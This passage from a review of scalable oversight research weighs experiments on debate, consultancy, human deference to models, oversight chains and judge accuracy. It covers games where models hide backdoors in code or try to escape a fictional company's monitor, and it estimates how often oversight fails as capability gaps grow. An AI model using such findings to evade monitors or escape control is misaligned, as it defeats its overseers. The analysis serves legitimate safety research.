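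They also say that the failure is structural and not due to the experiment's scale. That is hard to reconcile with the limitations they list, which include small models, little computing power and short chains of subclaims. If a model cannot split a question into relevant parts, the experiment cannot test what happens when the parts are cleverly chosen. The study gives some reason to doubt that small models can learn this game with little training, which the theorem alone could not have settled.

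Guan and Hou's experiment provides almost no evidence about obfuscation, because they did not construct arguments with hidden flaws or measure whether the prover produced any. The results also could not contradict the theorem, because its guarantees apply only to stable arguments and competent players, and the experiment had neither. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate.

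They propose building a better test in stages. Researchers would begin with final claims that a program can check, train the estimator until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let the two players adapt to each other. Tests with deliberately hidden flaws would come last. A simpler experiment could start sooner, using capable models without further training. Researchers could plant one error in a long argument, confirm that neither player can locate it, and compare how often the old and new rules let the argument through. They would also need to test sound arguments of the same length, because a method that rejects every long argument would reject the flawed ones too.

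## Whether human overseers check answers or defer to the model

Debate and decomposition both end with a person deciding whether a claim is correct. That person may check the claim or defer to the model, and when the model is usually right, both approaches can produce the same score. They differ on the questions the model gets wrong, where oversight is needed.

### People with an unreliable assistant

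In 2022 Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the sandwiching proposal. Paid participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which range from secondary school to professional level. The other answered questions about QuALITY stories in five minutes each, too little time to read the story.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
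|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best automatic prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than either people or the model alone, even though they used the crudest method available, an ordinary conversation. What they reported doing also sounded like oversight. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it. Bowman and colleagues called the results "an encouraging sign that scalable oversight will be tractable to study", which is more a claim that research on oversight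 is feasible than a claim that this method works.

The researchers did not think the method was good enough for more capable systems. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not, although their accuracy hardly improved over time. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants on each task, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, too high to represent non-experts. That was reasonable, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since votes on exam questions that reached the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time.

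### Answering what one knows and accepting the rest

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. In a repeat with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

Recchia and colleagues think part of the success may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. A person knows the answers to 40 and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of those right, for a total of 55. The model also gets 55 right and is equally accurate on both groups, so it is right on 22 of the 40 that the person knows and 33 of the other 60. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the 60, the total is 40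 + 33, or 73. That is 18 more than either gets alone, even though the person hasn't checked any of the model's arguments and has accepted all 27 of its wrong answers on the unfamiliar questions.

The pair's advantage over the model alone is

gain = k(1 − a)

where k is the share of questions the person knows and a is the model's accuracy on those questions. In the example, that is 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.18. If the model improves to 95%, the gain shrinks to 0.02, and it disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. Harder questions have the same effect because they reduce k. The rule therefore stops helping in the situation that scalable oversight is meant for.

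The same arithmetic comes close to Bowman's result. If people who scored 57.2% alone were guessing whenever they did not know, they knew about 43% of the answers. Copying a 57.2% model on the rest would give 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4%. This doesn't prove that they copied the model whenever they did not know. The model probably does worse than its average on questions that people find hard, which would lower the predicted score, and real checking could then explain part of the score they achieved. Longer conversations may also have been associated with wrong answers because people talk longer about hard questions, even if talking helps.

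The reading task is harder to explain this way. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and accuracy, and few people could have known the answers without consulting the story. Searching the text for the model's quotations is a real check and probably accounts for much of the gain, but it requires a reliable text to search.

Broader research on people working with AI points the same way. *Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding people usually lowered accuracy.

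### Cross-examining a model that is usually right

Recchia's group then tried to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Without the model's help, they were right 55% of the time. They could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and the instructions explained the tactics that Bowman's participants had recommended. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

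People who talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). A second group first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate, and scored 73%, not significantly different from the model. The planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments, but an exploratory analysis found that people who read them were more accurate than the first group when the model was wrong.

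The transcripts described in the extended version of *Confirmation bias* show how much participants checked the model's answers. Each participant faced one question that the model had previously answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 (38%) got it right, below the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the correct answer this time. The researchers credited 40 people with drawing out a contradiction or working out the answer from what the model told them, so successful questioning caught about a fifth of the model's errors.

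Participants also rejected correct answers. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly. Compared with always agreeing with the model, catching its errors raised their accuracy by about nine points, but doubting its correct answers lowered it by about thirteen. That tradeoff could still be worthwhile for an overseer if missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm. Plain accuracy weights both mistakes equally, so it makes blind agreement look better than it would be in a safety review.

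Recchia and colleagues doubt that the successful tactics would keep working. Looking for contradictions works when a model is confused, but a capable model could lie without contradicting itself, and a consistently mistaken model could also avoid contradictions.

### Twenty minutes of research

The main study gave people more time and an independent source of evidence. Recchia's group recruited 106 British freelancers and published its hypotheses in advance. Each participant answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct. This is open consultancy because the model chose which answer to argue for. Half also received six questions from GPT-4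 that might help them check its answer.

The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not (p = 0.19). Among the first 67 people to finish, the group with suggestions did significantly worse. That difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and offered $15 per correct answer. The suggestions were also mediocre. Where GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

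More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research was of some use. One participant who found nothing disputing a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

People have some reason to trust an answer more when a search finds nothing wrong with it. Suppose a person gives an answer a 75% chance of being right, and a search exposes 30 of every 100 wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the person should become 81% confident. But confidence in the 30 exposed answers would fall to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should drop from 75% to 57%. In the study, it rose, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation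 bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Other explanations would produce the same pattern. Participants may initially have trusted GPT-4 less than its track record justified, so any reassurance raised their confidence. The web pages they found may also have been misleading in the same way as GPT-4's training data. To separate these effects, the study would have needed to randomly assign some participants to do the research before seeing the model's answer.

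The closest to such a group were ten people who used web search and no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Because the group was small and recruited separately, its results can't show that seeing the model's answer held the others back. They do suggest that some people can investigate these questions well, and that the average score of ordinary participants may understate what a selected overseer could do.

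Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested two simple aids on two-choice questions, with lay judges and no multi-turn debate. Expert judges or easier checking might reduce the bias. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model, so the most realistic comparison has largely not been made.

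Overseers may also be biased before they consult the model. Someone assessing whether a model is truthful about its own alignment usually knows what the model will claim, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. In that case, a debate would start with a judge who already favours one side.

### Debate when neither side has the model's endorsement

In 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a better result for human judges. Across five experiments, they collected 507 judgments, each from a different person. Participants first chose between two statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only paid for research and lost interest. Some then read a three-round debate in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements, and chose again. Others questioned a single copy in an assigned consultancy.

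The main result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 people (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than after a debate.

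The arguments seem to have had a real effect on judges in the debate group, who abandoned 35% of their wrong answers but only 11% of their right ones. Random guessing would have overturned both at the same rate. Some of the improvement could still have come from people guessing again, since the group began below 50%. Judges also remained far from reliable, and their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance in a sample of this size.

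A person who ignored the debate and asked Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have done much better than the judges. Carro and colleagues did not measure the debater's own accuracy, but several less capable models chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time without help. By the standard Recchia's group applies, debate again did much worse than deference. Judges could not defer, because copies of the same model defended both statements and nothing indicated which one the model would have chosen on its own.

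This difference in design may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Recchia's participants knew that the answer they were shown was probably right, and even those who read arguments for both sides could ask the model to choose a side. Carro's participants had only the arguments. The debaters in Carro's study were also far more capable than GPT-3.5 and had three rounds instead of one. The study doesn't establish that debate prevents deference, because its judges had nothing to defer to.

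In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about COVID-19 with advice from a single consultant, who sometimes argued against their first answer. When that happened, judges who had been wrong switched to the correct answer 75% of the time, but judges who had been right switched to the wrong one 51% of the time. They did not defer completely, but they checked poorly. Among judges with mainstream views about the pandemic, a right answer turned into a wrong one in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates, which suggests that an opponent helped mainly by keeping people from being talked out of correct answers.

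### Votes, discussion and related questions

Several other claims in Carro's study have weaker support. Carro and colleagues infer transfer to related questions partly because people who answered a related question ended up about as accurate as people who answered the debated one (p = 1.0). But the interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are consistent with both complete transfer and almost none. The finding that less confident judges gained more from debate is also uncertain, because the difference was about four points and never approached significance.

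The highest human score, 65.3%, came from simulated groups. The researchers took 216 people who had already judged debates in three of the experiments, sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. Groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant with either method, and the 62.5% and 65.3% scores differ by only two groups. Because many of the votes came from the same people as the main result, the group scores show what aggregation can add but are not independent evidence that debate works.

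Real discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After judging a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. As with the freelancers' online research, people put in more effort and became more confident but not more accurate.

### Weak models in place of people

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgments from models. Most model judges gained little or nothing when they received the debates without any instruction about what to believe.

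| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | <0.01 |

The stronger models had probably met the relevant facts during training, so they had much less to learn than the people did. To imitate a misinformed person, the researchers told some judges to hold a false general belief about the topic and others to hold a true one. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more likely to follow the belief it was given. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly overall, from 50.3% to 60.1%, as did GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%. The paper's title, that weaker models do not correct their judgments through debate, is too sweeping for these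 results.

It is also unclear what the assigned beliefs measured. Judges had instructions to answer from a given point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept to the false belief might have found the arguments weak, or might have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges who disagreed with the majority often gave in during discussion, and when they did, they more often abandoned a correct answer than a wrong one. Going from three judges to seven did not improve final accuracy. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but those judges also had different invented personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety mattered.

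The COVID-19 study reached a more favourable conclusion about model judges. Model judges given a human-like profile and set of beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without a profile. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* presents this as a reason to use such judges for oversight. However, being more accurate than people is a defect in a judge meant to stand in for them in experiments, because experimenters cannot use a judge that already knows the facts to test whether an argument would help someone who doesn't.

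*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper by some of Carro's group, warned that a model judge may reproduce human judgment poorly where prior beliefs matter. The later results support the warning but don't settle whether model judges make debate look better or worse than it would with human judges, since debate looked harmful with Gemma-3-4B as the judge and modestly useful with GPT-5.2.

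Model judges are still useful for discarding bad designs cheaply, provided that people also judge a sample of the same transcripts. The comparison should cover which answers each kind of judge changes, because judges with the same average accuracy may be misled by different arguments. Asking a model about events after its training data ended would make its ignorance more like a person's than instructing it to believe something false would.

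Deference needs to be tested separately. Recchia's group suggests showing judges the model's ordinary answer before the oversight method begins, so that they start with the bias a real overseer would have. In Carro's debates, this would mean telling people which statement Claude Opus 4.5 preferred and how often it was right, then scoring the cases where it was wrong on their own. Debate would do better than trusting the model if it still corrected a good share of those errors without making people reject many more of the model's right answers.

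## How far results from today's models carry to stronger ones

Most of the experiments described so far paired an overseer with a model only somewhat more capable than itself. Superhuman AI could be much further ahead of the people who oversee it. Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about whether results from a small gap hold across a large one. Some evidence comes from comparing the experiments with the real problem, and some from measuring how oversight changes as the gap between existing models grows.

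### How the experiments differ from the real problem

A judge and the model it judges have often learned from much the same text, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models graded other models' answers without an answer key. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike.

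Suppose a model gets 10 answers wrong. A judge with the same weaknesses might miss 8 of them, while a judge with different weaknesses might miss 2. Experiments with model judges may therefore understate how many errors people could catch, since people did not learn from the same data as the models.

Many test questions come from public datasets, and the stronger model may have seen the answers during training. This favours weak-to-strong training, because the supervisor only has to elicit answers that people have already written down, and no such answers exist for questions beyond human ability. Debate can instead look less useful than it is, since a judge who already knows the answer has nothing to gain from the arguments.

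Researchers also choose tasks they can grade. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looked for the hardest such tasks and found that most available benchmarks were either nearly solved or had unreliable answer keys. Few of the tested models were trying to mislead anyone unless a prompt told them to. A model that learned to deceive during training would have had practice against its overseer, so testing models without that practice probably makes oversight look easier than it will be.

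These differences don't all shift the results in the same direction, so expecting a bit less from every method won't correct for them.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of the gap directly. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They drew on 14 models, had each play both roles, and used four games:

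- In Debate, the Guard is a judge who must pick the right answer after two Houdinis have argued for opposite sides.
- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

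Each model received two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins one in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. They used those scores as a rough measure of general capability.

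In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. This is to be expected in Debate, where a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent. In Mafia, models improved in both roles, but faster as Guards. The most worrying result was in Backdoor Code, where greater capability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard.

Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 Arena points above the overseer. Their estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

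The estimate for Debate is less than two percentage points above guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, which helps explain why Debate seems far better than they do. The estimate does not support the hope that debate helps more as the gap widens, although the experiment did not compare judges with and without a debate.

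### Chains of overseers

Those estimates already allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for each step. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general capability, the formula in Engels and colleagues becomes

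P = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

where D is the total gap, n is the number of steps, and A is how far a Guard's rating exceeds that of an equally capable Houdini. For a gap of 800 points, it gives these results:

| Guard's win rate against an equal | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 91% | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 99% | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

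Dividing the gap into smaller steps helps only if the game strongly favours the overseer to begin with, because otherwise each additional step mainly adds another chance to fail. When the overseer has that advantage, smaller steps improve the odds considerably, until there are so many that the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit. Even in the best result in the table, oversight fails about one time in eight. For a chain of ten steps to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

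The advantage may also change as models become more capable. In Backdoor Code, Guards did better than equally capable Houdinis at low capability, but the Houdinis improved faster. The calculations favour two oversight steps for a certain range of capability gaps and a single step for larger gaps, because the later overseers would be at a disadvantage.

### What the extrapolation assumes

The models' Arena scores ran from 1103, for Llama 3.2 3B, to 1377, for a version of GPT-4o, so the widest gap in the data was 274 points. The figures for a 400-point gap depend on extending the fitted lines, which might not stay straight. In a simple counting game that the researchers used to test their method, ratings stopped rising once models had found the perfect strategy.

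Backdoor Code gives a specific reason to doubt that current trends will hold for stronger models. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among backdoors that did work, Guards caught those written by strong models as often as those written by weak ones. Once nearly every backdoor works, Houdinis have little left to gain this way. Their ratings might then level off, or they might climb faster if models learn to hide flaws better. The existing data aren't enough to determine which.

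The models playing Houdini were also trying to escape only because a prompt told them to. In Wargames, models of all abilities tried much the same strategies, which the researchers suggest may be why the stronger ones did not win more often. A model that really wanted to escape would have more reason to look for new strategies.

Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that the steps are independent. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the figure is 95%, though a failure would then affect every overseer in the chain. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors better or worse.

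A more basic problem is that a win for the Guard does not make the stronger model trustworthy. A Guard that finds a backdoor has caught a model that writes backdoors, and nobody should promote that model to overseer. A real chain of oversight would need training to correct the model at each step, which none of the four games included.

Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments in early 2025. With newer models, researchers could probably observe a 400-point gap directly, which would test the prediction better than further work on the curve.

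### Mistakes that are harder to catch

Another way to study the gap is to keep the overseer the same and give it work from stronger models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves, while stronger ones made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it.

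Suppose the weaker model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the checker catches 68% of those errors, so 16 wrong answers get through. If the stronger model gets only 20 of 100 wrong but the checker catches 17% of them, about 17 get through. Someone relying on the checker would then accept about as many wrong answers from the stronger model as from the weaker one.

A more capable checker was not always more accurate. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, however good the checker was at solving problems. Zhou and colleagues tested models up to the level of GPT-4o, without a critic or other assistance, so their results describe the problem oversight methods have to solve but don't measure how well those methods work.

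Even judges trained specifically for the job can be less accurate on answers from stronger models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models as judges, using three methods for each, on answers from older, weaker models. The judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs written by newer, stronger models. On olympiad-style mathematics, all nine judges were less accurate than they had been on the weaker models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. On a broader set of exam questions, the drop was at most 1.8 points.

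Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges go out of date. However, their full results show that the three models also lost accuracy on the stronger answers without any training as judges. On mathematics, the average loss was about 3.5 points for the untrained models and 3.6 for the trained ones. Much of the decline may therefore come from the stronger answers being harder to judge, as in Zhou's experiment, rather than from out-of-date training.

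Retraining on the stronger models' answers helped by up to 7.6 points, but it required an answer key. The study also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so we can learn little from it about the hardest ones. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, in one case by ten points.

Changing the judge's task may work better than training the judge. *FormalJudge* (2026) uses a model only to extract individual facts from a record of an AI agent's behaviour, and leaves the logical reasoning to a conventional program. Ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but a 7-billion-parameter judge using this method remained accurate even with the largest agents. Few other results show a small overseer remaining accurate with a much larger model. The method requires a precise definition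 of misbehaviour, which is hardest to give for fuzzy tasks.

### A common measure for different methods

Instead of judge accuracy, Sudhir and colleagues measure the advantage a model gains by arguing for the truth. They call this the agent score difference, and it can be calculated for any method in which a judge ends up assigning probabilities to answers. For their experiment they used a variant based on squared errors, which simplifies to

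score = 2(p − q)

Here p is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and q is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that. The maximum is 2.

The experiment used 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. A single argument for one side, used as a simplified model of RLHF, scored 1.23. The gap between debate and consultancy is large, but the gain over the judge alone is small. When the two debaters speak simultaneously, q is 1 − p, so by these scores debate raised the judge's average confidence in the true answer from about 81% to 85 or 86%.

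To predict what will happen with stronger models, Sudhir and colleagues compared each method's score with how persuasive the models were. In debate, the truth had a larger advantage when the models were more persuasive, which they take as a sign that debate will continue to work as models improve. But they had only five combinations of model and tools, too few to support a forecast. In the same analysis, the single-argument method improved several times faster than debate, and the trends for four versions of consultancy ranged from steeply negative to steeply positive.

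The score also relies on models prompted to imitate dishonest ones. Because it is an average, Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at a method's worst scores, since a single piece of vulnerable code could let an AI copy itself out of a company's control.

### Will the gap stay small?

Optimists can reply that overseers may never be much weaker than the models they oversee. Kenton and colleagues describe having each generation of models judge the next as "a natural way that AGI development could proceed". If so, overseers would realistically face only a small gap in ability, and results from an experiment like theirs, in which the model started slightly less capable than its judge, would apply fairly directly to future models.

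It also helps that checking tends to be easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step of three models' solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and the models then checked their own steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This shows that the models did better than approving every step, since a checker that did that would agree with the annotators exactly as often as the steps were right. That is a low standard for an overseer, so the result only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

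Neighbouring generations can also differ more in ability than one would expect from their names. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% of the visual puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%. Debate still helped Opus 4.5 judge Opus 4.6 despite this gap, but developers cannot assume that every step between generations will be small on every task. Other things also change between generations besides the size of the gap. For example, a weak-to-strong method that had worked well on small models brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

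The gap between the people at the start of the chain and the newest model grows with each generation, even if the gap between neighbouring models does not. Those people would have to trust judges whose work they could no longer check. If models' mistakes keep becoming more alike, as Goel and colleagues found, every judge could miss an error that all the generations share.

The argument makes small-gap experiments more relevant, but it also means their methods must be much more reliable. A method that catches half of a model's serious deceptions might be useful to an overseer facing a single large gap. But a chain of ten overseers that each caught half would be nearly certain to miss one. So far, no experiment on debate or weak-to-strong training has come close to the reliability that a long chain would need.

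### Mathematics as a test with a real gap

AI now exceeds most experts in much of mathematics, so researchers could test human overseers against a model more capable than they are, without simulating the gap by hiding a text from the judge or using a weak model in that role. They could also check the model's proofs without relying on anyone's ability to follow the argument, because proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

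In such a test, a strong model would write ordinary-language proofs of research-level statements, some true and some false. The researchers would have formal proofs of the true statements and formal disproofs of the false ones, so they would know that any argument for a false statement contains an error, even if no human can find it. Undergraduates, graduate students and specialists would each judge the proofs, alone and with a critic's help. Comparing the groups would show how a method's benefit changes with the gap in ability between judge and model, using people in place of the models that Engels and colleagues tested. The researchers could also train the model to get its false proofs accepted, so that the test includes a real attempt to mislead.

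Overseers in mathematics could ask for the formal proof, so the experiment would be valuable mainly for what it suggests about other subjects. But mathematics may be a favourable case. A plan for deploying an AI system safely could be logically valid and still depend on a false claim about how the system will behave, which no proof assistant would detect.

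## Which results should move optimists and pessimists

An optimist and a pessimist could agree on every number from an experiment like that and still disagree about what it meant. They can avoid much of this by saying beforehand how likely each outcome is on their own view. A result then supports whichever view made it likelier, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of the support:

odds after = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | not A)

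Here A is the claim that the agenda can succeed, and P(result | A) is the probability of getting the result if A is true.

### How far one result should move belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the agenda can succeed, and then an experiment finds no gain. Oversight experiments are hard to get right, so the chance of a null result might be 70% even if the agenda can succeed, and 90% if it cannot. The person should then lower their estimate from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%. These numbers are invented, like those in this section's other examples, but they show why a single null result should often change someone's view only slightly.

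A null result is stronger evidence against the agenda when a workable method would usually pass the test. If a null result has a 20% chance when the agenda can succeed and a 90% chance when it cannot, the same person's confidence that it can succeed should drop to 18%.

The same assumptions determine how much a success should count. In the first experiment, a gain has a probability of 0.3 if the agenda can succeed and 0.1 if it cannot, so a gain should raise belief from 50% to 75%. Before the experiment, the person should expect a null 80% of the time and a gain 20% of the time. Weighted by those probabilities, belief after a null (44%) and belief after a gain (75%) average to the starting 50%. A pessimist who counts nulls against the agenda therefore has to count gains in its favour, and here each gain should count for more than each null.

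Some impressive results are about equally likely whether optimists or pessimists are right. Anthropic reports that its AI agents' fixes for bad behaviour kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on. Most pessimists about scalable oversight could have predicted this success, because they worry about failures that nobody can measure, and the agents had benchmarks for all ten of the failures they worked on.

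### Several nulls with one flaw

Three independent null results of the first kind would leave belief at 32%, because their combined probability is 0.7³ under one view and 0.9³ under the other. But experiments in the same field are rarely independent.

Suppose there is an even chance that all three experiments share a flaw, such as a judge too weak to follow any argument, that guarantees a null whether or not the agenda can succeed. Without the flaw, a null has a probability of 0.4 if the agenda can succeed and 0.8 if it cannot. Each experiment alone still has null probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. But three nulls now leave belief that the agenda can succeed at 41%, compared with 44% after one. They mainly raise the probability of the flaw, from 50% to 78%. A fourth experiment without the flaw would move belief much more, from 41% to 26% after a null or to 68% after a gain.

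Many of the null results on debate probably overlap like this. The two early reading experiments came from one group and used the same kind of passage with a strict time limit. Kenton's 2024 tests without an article covered five tasks, but the debaters were always copies of one model with no debate training. When Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters in 2026, they found a benefit. That fits the idea that lack of training was a shared flaw, though they also changed the task and the measure. Lack of training can't explain every null result, because *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* notes that an earlier attempt to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

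Optimists have to give successes less weight in the same way. The gains in the 2023 study of human debaters, in Khan's experiment and in the first training experiments were all measured on one reading test, with the story hidden from the judge. If hiding the story favours debate for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, these successes together are only slightly better evidence than any one of them alone.

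### Noisy tests, few models and single runs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. When power is low, a null result is likely whether optimists or pessimists are right. Two results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* show that the measured effect and its uncertainty are more useful than the label "null".

With the gpt-oss models, debate produced a measured gain of 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. If errors follow a normal distribution, that result is only about 1.2 times as likely if debate has no effect as if it adds three points. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still give the three-point gain a 45% probability. With the small Qwen pair, the measured change was −0.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. That result is almost six times as likely if debate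 has no effect as if it adds three points.

Low power also affects Arcadia Alignment's finding that optimizing the critic adds little. When the proposer has only a few solutions to choose from, even a perfect critic could improve the choice only to a limited degree. A slightly better critic rarely changes which solution is chosen, and keeping only the best critiques leaves so few that the estimate becomes noisy. The researchers suggest repeating the test where optimizing the proposer alone has started to make its answers worse, since optimists and pessimists predict clearly different results only there.

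Testing a few models on many questions, such as 976 programming problems, gives a fairly precise estimate for each pairing of debater and judge but little evidence about how much other pairings would differ. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also reports about 30 comparisons, which would produce one or two "significant" results on average even if there were no real effects. Its three main gains remain significant after a correction for the five main comparisons. A much stricter correction for all 30 would raise the p-value for the Claude Opus pairing from 0.003 to 0.09, while the other two p-values would stay below 0.03.

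Training experiments have the same problem, because luck early in training can affect a whole run. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87% probability that debate reaches the higher peak, or odds of about 770 to 1, but this figure comes from many answers produced by only seven runs, four with debate and three without. If the two methods were equally good, the debate runs would still have a 1 in 35 chance of having the four highest peaks, so ranking seven runs by their peaks could not justify odds close to 770 to 1. The debate runs also differed in word limits or instructions, although their results varied about as much as those of the baseline runs, which differed only in their random seeds.

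### Missing failures and tuned protocols

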